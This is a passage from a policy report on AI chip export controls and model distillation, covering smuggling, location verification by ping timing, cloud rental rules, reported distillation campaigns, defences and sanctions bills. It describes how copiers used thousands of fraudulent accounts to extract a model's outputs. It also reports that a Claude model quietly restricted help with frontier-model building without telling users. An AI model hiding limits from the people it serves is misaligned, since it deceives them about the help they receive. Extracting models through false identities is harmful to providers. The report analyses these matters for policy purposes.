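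The self-sufficiency argument is weaker for equipment. A chip is out of date within a few years, but a lithography machine can produce chips for a decade or more, and China has no good replacement for it. Refusing to sell chips while still selling and repairing the machines is probably the worst combination for anyone who wants to preserve a lead, because it gives Chinese manufacturers both customers and the means to supply them. The coalition would therefore do better to agree on equipment and repairs first, even if its members never agreed about the H200. IFP recommends tightening controls on both chips and equipment.

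Allied companies would bear much of the cost. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), although MATCH would not end all of those sales. ChinaTalk puts income from servicing tools in China at up to 25% for some companies. Lower sales would also leave less money to develop the next generation of machines, which helps keep the allies ahead.

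*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government calls the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The Dutch trade minister planned to be in Washington on December 9 and 10 to argue against it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection in July. China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths that many manufacturers need. American toolmakers have already given up their servicing work in China's advanced factories, so they would lose little more under the bill, and foreign competitors would no longer be able to do that work in their place.

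## Finding smuggled chips and rented computing power

An export licence covers one sale to one named buyer. After the sale, officials often don't know where the chips are or who is using them. A Chinese company that can't buy restricted chips directly may get them from a reseller in another country, which breaks American law. It can also rent computing power over the internet from chips located abroad, which American export rules mostly did not address until November 2026.

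### Resale through third countries

In a typical resale, a company outside China tells the seller it will use the chips itself, then passes them on. Many of these buyers are shell companies, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* It also cites a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, that went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Chips bound for China often have a stated destination in Southeast Asia, according to GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location checks and would profit from a law requiring them. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that universities are another route.

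Some foreign buyers are subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The withdrawal of the AI diffusion rule left it unclear whether sales to them still needed a licence. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they do, wherever the subsidiary is, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Houston company and its owner in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the allegations are true, the Super Micro case is more worrying, because export controls rely on manufacturers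 to check their customers.

### How many chips reach China

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it indisputable that chips are reaching China illegally but says the exact volume is unknown. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 it used reported deals and other indirect evidence to estimate that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

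If the chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100, 10,000 of them would take 225 days to train the 400-billion-parameter example model, while 140,000 could train five copies at once in 90 days.

The dollar figures in the debate are mostly not estimates of smuggling at all:

| Figure | What it measures | Why it can't give a total |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | Sales by one smuggling ring | Covers only one case |
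| $4.6 billion | Chips imported by a company under US scrutiny | Counts purchases, whether or not the chips went to China |
| $12 billion | Reported deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company under US scrutiny | Only some of the chips may have gone to China |

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* gives the $2.5 billion figure, the importer's figure comes from C4ADS, and Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports the Megaspeed deals. Adding these figures together could count some chips more than once.

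### Using delay to locate a chip

Location verification would let a regulator or manufacturer check where a chip is after its sale. The most promising method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message, called a ping:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
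3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was new.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signals could have travelled.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five of them travelling each way:

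200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, but the chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, which also have data centres within 1,000 km.

Real networks are slower than this calculation assumes. Jakarta is about 900 km from Singapore, but if the cable route is one and a half times as long and network equipment adds 4 milliseconds, the reply takes 17.5 milliseconds. That puts the chip within 1,750 km of Singapore, which still excludes Hainan. Another 3 milliseconds of congestion raises the limit to 2,050 km, which no longer excludes Hainan.

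A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so tampering can only make the chip look farther away. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers this method harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. Because a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, the server can send many pings and use the fastest reply, and a regulator can put servers close to large data centres. Closeness matters most near the Chinese border. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under 2 milliseconds to verify its location.

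The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If a chip doesn't answer, the method also can't show whether it is in China, broken or switched off. Some honest owners would have chips that can't answer for security reasons, because RAND's highest security level calls for a completely isolated network, which can't connect to an outside server. Those sites would need inspections or a trusted server inside the building.

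Most importantly, a ping can't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass every test even if a Chinese company rented it all day.

IAPS thinks developers could soon add delay-based checks through software alone, fairly cheaply. CSET, however, expects a feasible but "non-trivial" cost and thinks people have given too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. It still finds that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive.

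Location checks provide leads that someone would still have to investigate. Suppose a million chips are abroad and smugglers have diverted 1% of them. If the checks flag 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flag 2% of the others, they produce 9,500 correct alarms and 19,800 false ones. Only about a third of the flagged chips would be in the wrong place. Because chips sit together in data centres, one visit could settle thousands of alarms.

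### Registers and inspections

A ping is useful only if someone knows where the chip should be. Belfield proposed giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording every change of owner, with random audits to check the records. CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers.

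Inspectors can catch large diversions by checking a random sample of chips, but they will often miss small ones. If a register lists 1,000 chips at a site and 100 are missing, an inspector who asks to see 50 chosen at random has a better than 99% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only ten are missing, the chance falls to about 40%.

Audits also need to be a surprise. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a main American bill on the subject calls only for "periodic" audits, which would give an owner time to move evidence before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is good, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

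### Rented computing power

BIS has not treated cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent restricted chips in a third country, train a model on them and download the weights.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the problem by regulating chip exports rather than the rental service. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. A data centre that starts doing so after receiving the chips also needs a licence. BIS will decide each case separately, so the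 rule is not a ban. Chinese companies can still rent chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show people, and somebody will have to check that they aren't using the same chips to train a language model.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, or 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Training the example model on 758 H100s would take about eight years, so the threshold is low enough to prevent a frontier training run at one site. But training the 30-billion-parameter distilled model from the earlier example would take only about four weeks.

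The rule took effect on November 19. Data centres that already supplied such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027, 90 days later, or face restrictions on future chip purchases. The rule probably doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay there are never exported. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies may challenge them.

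Controls on rented computing power depend on the provider knowing its customer. A useful identity check would establish who really owns the company and where its ultimate parent is located, as well as the name on the account. Similar checks could help against distillation. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China already requires exporters to give BIS a list of intended remote users with links to China and seven other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The rule also requires limits on transferring model weights.

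Reports of very large training runs could catch customers who pass identity checks with false details. A provider can report a run without reading the customer's data, because the number of chips and the hours of use give a rough estimate of the computation. Renting 5,000 H100s for 90 days at the same efficiency as the example model would supply about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the EU's threshold. For less common cases, Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it could be in use for an unreported run.

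A Biden executive order required American companies to report large training runs and large cloud jobs for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new reporting requirement would work best if coalition governments combined the reports, because a customer could otherwise split its work among providers in several countries. Splitting a training run this way is technically hard, but splitting the work of running a finished model is much easier.

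### Cargo checks in Panama

So far Pax Silica has contributed a plan to check cargo. In August the State Department invited bids for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to flag those that look risky and speed up the rest. Bureaucracy Times found that applications closed eight days after the announcement. The official listing allows an award of up to $50 million but puts the programme's total funding at $0, which the department has not explained. As of November 17, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

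Even a working system would probably do little to find smuggled AI chips at first. Panama is far from the Southeast Asian routes that worry investigators, and small, expensive goods like chips usually travel by air. The pilot would be more useful as a test of whether customs services can share shipping records, which they would also need to do in Singapore or Malaysia.

### The bills in Congress

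| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to come with a way to detect diversion | Cleared a House committee in March, then became a candidate for the annual defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House 369–22 in January, still before Congress in late July |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced in the House in June |
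| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling | Passed the Senate unanimously in May |

The Chip Security Act has the best prospects, because the House's text of the defence bill includes a measure on tracking chips, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, backed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But the Chip Security Act has become weaker. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) required each covered chip to have a way to verify its location before export. The version a House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including audits, and applies "to the maximum extent practicable".

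Both versions give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman considers that far too slow, but Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a set of methods that would take about a year to implement.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating cloud services than the November rule does. It was still moving through Congress in July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The Cloud Security Act is much less demanding for providers, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), and a voluntary system will mostly receive information from companies that were already careful. The whistleblower bill covered in NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation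 to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) might produce better evidence, because people inside a smuggling business know things that pings can't detect.

### Privacy, security and trust

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account.

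Supporters have a reasonable answer to privacy concerns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies would hold the location data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A distance accurate to a few hundred kilometres also reveals less than a delivery address. A register of owners would be more sensitive, because it would show how much computing power each company has and where.

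Security is a harder problem. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into systems that use the chips. Critics compare these features to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. A location check doesn't need such access, but it adds software that responds to outside messages, and any such software can have flaws. Independent experts should be able to examine the code before a government makes it compulsory.

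Foreign buyers may also fear that a chip able to report its location could later be ordered to shut down. Signing a random number doesn't give anyone that power, but a future software update could, and buyers can't easily rule that out while the manufacturer controls the updates. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shut-off functions in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches". The following month, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments, which probably added to buyers' distrust.

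Chinese suspicion matters little if the aim is to keep chips out of China anyway, but it would be a bigger problem if buyers in India, Brazil or the Gulf shared it and turned to Huawei. Several coalition governments could reassure those buyers by inspecting the design and jointly overseeing the servers, so that no single country controlled the system.

Rules meant to stop smuggling already burden honest buyers. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Singaporean cloud company may therefore wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same city gets its chips at once. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points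 out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has to do all of this work, has very few staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained and stopping smuggling as almost impossible for it. The November rule gives BIS more licences to process and more customers to investigate. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but BIS has to enforce it. Automatic checks could direct inspectors to the right buildings, but staff would still have to question shell company directors and prepare prosecutions.

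### Why one lenient member matters

If members of the coalition could trade chips without licences, a smuggler would need to get past only the member with the weakest enforcement. Suppose nine of ten members each catch half of attempted diversions and the tenth catches 5%. The group catches 45.5% if smugglers spread their attempts evenly, but only 5% if they all go through the tenth country. Better enforcement in the other nine would then make no difference.

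Renters of computing power can switch countries even more easily than chip smugglers, because they don't have to transport anything. If a Japanese provider turns a company away, the company can apply to a provider in a more lenient country the same afternoon. Members would need to share lists of refused customers and apply the same test of who ultimately owns a customer.

The lenient country may have reason to stay lenient, because it gets the data centres, jobs and tax revenue, while the harm to security falls on everyone. BIS has said it will consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. These resemble the penalties in the two-country example, but the United States alone would decide when to use them.

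This can become awkward, as it has for Singapore. On November 15, Singapore signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration as an American partner in protecting sensitive technology, and the same day BIS announced the rule that lists the country as a diversion risk. A coalition would need published criteria for putting a member under extra restrictions and for lifting them once that member had fixed the problem.

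## Copying a model through its outputs, and how it could be deterred

Distillation is another way around chip controls, but laws against smuggling hardware or stealing files don't cover it well because it involves neither. How strict the rules should be depends largely on how much of the original model's ability the copy gains, and there is much less public evidence about that than about who has been doing the copying.

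### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers at Google developed the classic form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. A large model, called the teacher, helps to train a smaller one, called the student. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible next token a probability. In classic distillation the student sees all of the teacher's probabilities and adjusts its own to match. A number called the loss measures the gap between the two:

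Loss = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. The loss is zero when p and q are equal for every token.

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is 0.7 ln(1.4) + 0.2 ln(0.67) + 0.1 ln(0.5), or about 0.085. Training changes the student's weights to reduce this loss.

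An outside copier usually sees only the text, in which each token is one random draw from the teacher's distribution. If the teacher writes the first token, the student's loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69, and the student learns only to make that token more likely. Averaged over many draws, the loss from text equals the classic loss plus a constant, which is 0.80 in this example. Both methods therefore train the student towards the same result, but a copier who sees only text needs many answers to learn what a single list of probabilities would show.

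Developers now use the word "distillation" more broadly. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) applies it to training on a teacher's written reasoning and to using the teacher as a judge. In the second case, the teacher grades the student's attempts at a task, and the developer uses the grades for reinforcement learning. The student may then learn to do things the teacher never demonstrated.

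### Permission makes the difference

Most distillation is routine. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Toner notes that academics regularly distil commercial models for research, and that companies largely accept this if the result does not compete with them. Some companies also sell distillation as a service. The White House memo that accused Chinese developers of abusing the technique also called its legitimate use a "vital part" of producing open models.

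American developers copy one another's models too. Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that his company, xAI, had at least partly distilled OpenAI's models, and said AI companies generally do this to each other.

The technique is the same in all of these cases, but they differ in whether the teacher model's owner agreed to it. The main American providers' terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. The accusations against Chinese developers also involve false identities and enormous scale.

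### The reported campaigns

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to ThreatBeat's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI said DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to disguise it, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The memo also mentioned university laboratories, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google described similar attempts against Gemini and said they had increased over the previous year.

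The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later that month. According to Anthropic, three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | Request data that led to specific researchers |
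| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

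In April the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. They accused Moonshot of using "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

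The three agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out data that the company took from American models. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the advisory's sharpest point, since the figure had convinced markets that a frontier model could be built for a few million dollars. But 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have cost only a few thousand dollars at ordinary prices. If DeepSeek's true costs were far higher, most of the difference must have come from research, failed experiments and other data.

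China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its training data could contain text written by those models. That answer concerns one model and one American company, so it does not address the 2026 claims.

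### How much ability passes to the copy

Early research suggested that copies were mostly superficial. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters first judged the copies about as good as ChatGPT, but closer tests showed that the copies had picked up its confident style and improved little on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

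A small model can gain a great deal from training on a reasoning model's written reasoning, at least in subjects where the developer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. In early 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

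At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 40 trillion used to train the 400-billion-parameter example model. That is too few to replace a frontier model's initial training. But 16 million is twenty times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, which is ample for the later stages that teach a text predictor to write code or act as an agent. Toner likewise concludes that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the process, but that the developer still has to build the rest.

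Anthropic argues that copying at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. By the 6ND formula, training a 30-billion-parameter model on all 32 billion tokens would take about 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 100 H100s could finish in a day and a half. Access to chips therefore hardly limits the copying step, though it does limit the initial training before it and the reinforcement learning that often follows. Anthropic's argument holds for the whole process of developing the model, but not for the copying itself.

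Safeguards probably pass to a student much less reliably than skills do. The copier chooses the questions, and a student that never sees the teacher refuse a dangerous request is unlikely to learn to refuse one. Refusals protect the teacher's most dangerous knowledge, because a model that declines to explain how to make a pathogen gives a copier nothing to train on. They protect less against hacking, since a student that has learned to program from harmless examples can use the skill for attacks. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to test whether distillation transfers or strips away safeguards, and whether models already available to download would give an attacker the same help.

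Nobody has publicly measured how much of China's progress comes from copying, and the estimates conflict. The September advisory calls distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, and a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), written with the House's committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on it. Toner considers distillation unlikely to be even the main factor and credits Chinese researchers with real innovation. Amodei took a middle position in a statement Anthropic published in July, saying that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

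Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two companies, yet is one of China's strongest developers. This makes it harder to argue that copying explains most of Chinese developers' progress. DeepSeek may have taken more from other providers, or from accounts that Anthropic did not find, but the February figures give no evidence that the companies that copied most gained most.

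### Checking the accusations

An accusation of distillation claims that a certain company sent the questions and that it trained a model on the answers. A provider can gather good evidence of who sent the questions from its own records. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions and said other companies had, in some cases, seen the same actors. A provider mostly has to infer that the answers were used for training, as Anthropic did when MiniMax's traffic matched the timing of a product launch.

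Outsiders cannot check either claim directly, because the records contain customers' private data and reveal how the provider detects misuse. All three American companies that reported campaigns also compete with the accused. But their accounts broadly agree, and the US government says it has its own information, so the campaigns very likely happened, though the details are less certain.

Public release dates contradict part of the September advisory. It says that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b,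 whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use and adapt.

These are probably drafting errors, but they matter because Congress is considering sanctions that would rest on findings of this kind. A coalition could ask a testing body such as CAISI or UK AISI to confidentially examine the records of at least two providers and publish how confident it is in each attribution. Allied governments would then have better evidence to act on than a competitor's claims.

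### What providers can do, and what it costs their customers

Providers can first check who their customers are. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up false accounts. But educational and start-up programmes exist to help students and small companies, which are the least able to produce corporate documents.

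AI companies have to compare activity across accounts to detect copying. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent near-identical requests for the same narrow skills.

Even an accurate detector will hurt some honest customers. Suppose a provider has five million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 24,880 honest ones. If the provider closed every flagged account, more than half of those closed would belong to honest customers, so it needs a second check and a quick appeal process. Toner expects many defences to cause such problems for ordinary commercial use.

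Another defence is to withhold the model's reasoning. Because written reasoning is good training material, providers often show customers only a summary of it, or nothing. This makes it harder for honest users to see why an answer went wrong, and outside researchers lose one of their best ways to notice a model misbehaving. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a further step Anthropic took in October 2026, a feature called preserved thinking that limits customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic warned that some customers' software would need adjusting, particularly programs that shorten long conversations or change a model's tools partway through.

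Watermarks could help to prove copying, though they don't prevent it. The provider uses a secret key to make the model favor certain words when several would serve equally well. Suppose the key favors half of all tokens, so that ordinary text contains 50% favored tokens, and a student model trained on watermarked text produces 52%. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, that excess is four standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 30,000 samples. In 2024 researchers at Meta found that they could detect such traces in a student model even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked.

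Watermarking seems to make little difference to users. When Google watermarked millions of Gemini's answers in a live experiment, users rated them about as highly as the others. But watermarking relies on choosing between equally good words, and computer code, which the reported campaigns mostly sought, offers few such choices. Finding the watermark in a student model also shows only that the student learned from the teacher's text, which its developer could have found on public web pages.

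Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint can connect a model to a particular account. The provider gives a suspected account a few harmless but peculiar answers and later checks whether a new model repeats them, much as mapmakers once drew false streets to catch rivals who copied their maps.

The September advisory goes further, recommending that providers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful. Anthropic had already learned how customers react to hidden changes. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which limited its help with building frontier models without showing users when it was doing so. The model's 319-page technical document described these limits, and Willison (2026) shared a post by Jonathon Ready that drew attention to the passage. Within days the company apologised and called the invisible limits "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement Willison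 also quotes. Anthropic had chosen invisible limits because users cannot probe a safeguard they can't see, so it could target the limits narrowly and wrongly restrict very few people.

Secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers is a bad idea, especially for frontier models. A flagged customer might be a hospital or an engineering company that acts on the answers. Outside evaluators also send large numbers of similar questions from coordinated accounts, so a provider could mistake them for copiers and make its model look less capable than it is. Openly refusing to answer or slowing the account down would avoid both problems.

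### Sharing warnings between companies

A copier that loses access to one provider can move to another, so providers benefit from warning each other. The advisory recommends this, and Anthropic says it already shares technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. But competitors that agree to refuse the same customers may break antitrust law, and the records they exchange can include personal data.

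IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) finds that the main House bill solves neither problem. Sokhansanj suggests building on an existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, which Congress had extended only until September 30, 2026. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported an attempt to create a new exemption. An exemption should cover sharing evidence of fraud but leave each company to decide independently whether to close an account. Otherwise, three or four providers could jointly shut a small competitor out of the market.

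### Why existing law fits badly

| Legal tool | What it could punish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Breaking a provider's terms | Winning damages from a company abroad, possibly behind a false name |
| Copyright | Copying protected work | A model's answers usually have no human author, and the copier never sees the code |
| Trade secrets | Taking secret information by improper means | The provider shows its answers to any paying customer |
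| Computer-misuse law | Access without authorisation | Breaking the terms of service is not enough |
| Export blacklist | Acting against American security interests | It cuts off only American goods and technology |
| Blocking sanctions | Conduct that the president or Congress names | They hurt only companies with assets or business in reach |

The trade-secret argument is the most contested. In a case about life-insurance quotes, an American appeals court let a claim proceed against a company that had collected a huge number of quotes from a public website, although each quote was free to anyone. A model provider could similarly argue that 13 million answers together reveal what no ordinary customer would learn. Sokhansanj thinks this would probably fail, because the insurance case involved a private database and allegations of copied software. IAPS proposes that Congress settle the question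 by treating large distillation campaigns as trade-secret theft, which would make further sanctions possible. Companies could then use the same definition against domestic competitors and researchers.

Computer-misuse law is more promising. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information does not break the main federal hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But someone copying a model who loses access and returns under a false name is getting around a barrier, and courts have upheld convictions of people who entered a public website with someone else's credentials. Prosecutors would still have to find a defendant they could arrest. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) concludes that existing laws are probably not enough against coordinated, state-backed campaigns.

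### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department identify foreign companies that carry out what it calls model extraction attacks, and those that sell access through false accounts. According to IAPS, officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, BIS's export blacklist, and the president could freeze their American assets. A House committee approved the bill 43–0 in April. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

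The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), which two senators from each party introduced, is stricter. Commerce would have 180 days to identify the companies and 210 days to add them to the Entity List. The bill would also require freezing their assets unless the president certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest. A third bill, described in Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), would have NIST write guidance for companies.

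The Senate bill defines an attack broadly, to include not only using false credentials and getting around access controls but also any extraction that breaks a provider's ban on using outputs to train another model. American companies would therefore decide, through their terms of service, which foreign companies face sanctions. Although the bill's title mentions adversaries, its definition of a "person of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. A start-up in Paris or Tokyo that trained a model on Claude's answers in breach of the terms could be sanctioned just as a Chinese state company could. The bill would not apply to American companies, so it would not cover xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models.

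### When copying stops paying

A company has a financial reason to copy as long as

G > C + pF

where G is what it gains, C is what the queries cost, p is the chance of a penalty and F is the penalty's size. The query cost is small. Sixteen million exchanges of 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, cost $480,000. At the much higher price that Anthropic set for Mythos Preview's output they would cost $4 million, still far below the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4.

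Suppose the answers save a developer $20 million. To deter copying through price alone, the provider would have to charge $625 per million tokens, more than 40 times its usual price, and it would lose its honest customers long before the copier gave up. Deterrence therefore has to come mainly from a penalty, and how large the penalty must be depends on how often it is imposed.

| Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed if copying saves $20 million | Penalty needed if defences halve the saving |
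|---|---|---|
| 5% | $390 million | $190 million |
| 10% | $195 million | $95 million |
| 50% | $39 million | $19 million |

Defences and penalties therefore support each other. Blocking half of the useful answers roughly halves the penalty that governments need to threaten, and better attribution reduces it further.

This still overstates how well penalties deter copying. Only the extra risk that copying brings deters a company, so the chance that it would be punished anyway has to be subtracted. If a developer thinks it has a 30% chance of being put on the Entity List if it copies and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and being listed would cost it $100 million, then copying raises its expected loss by $10 million, not $30 million.

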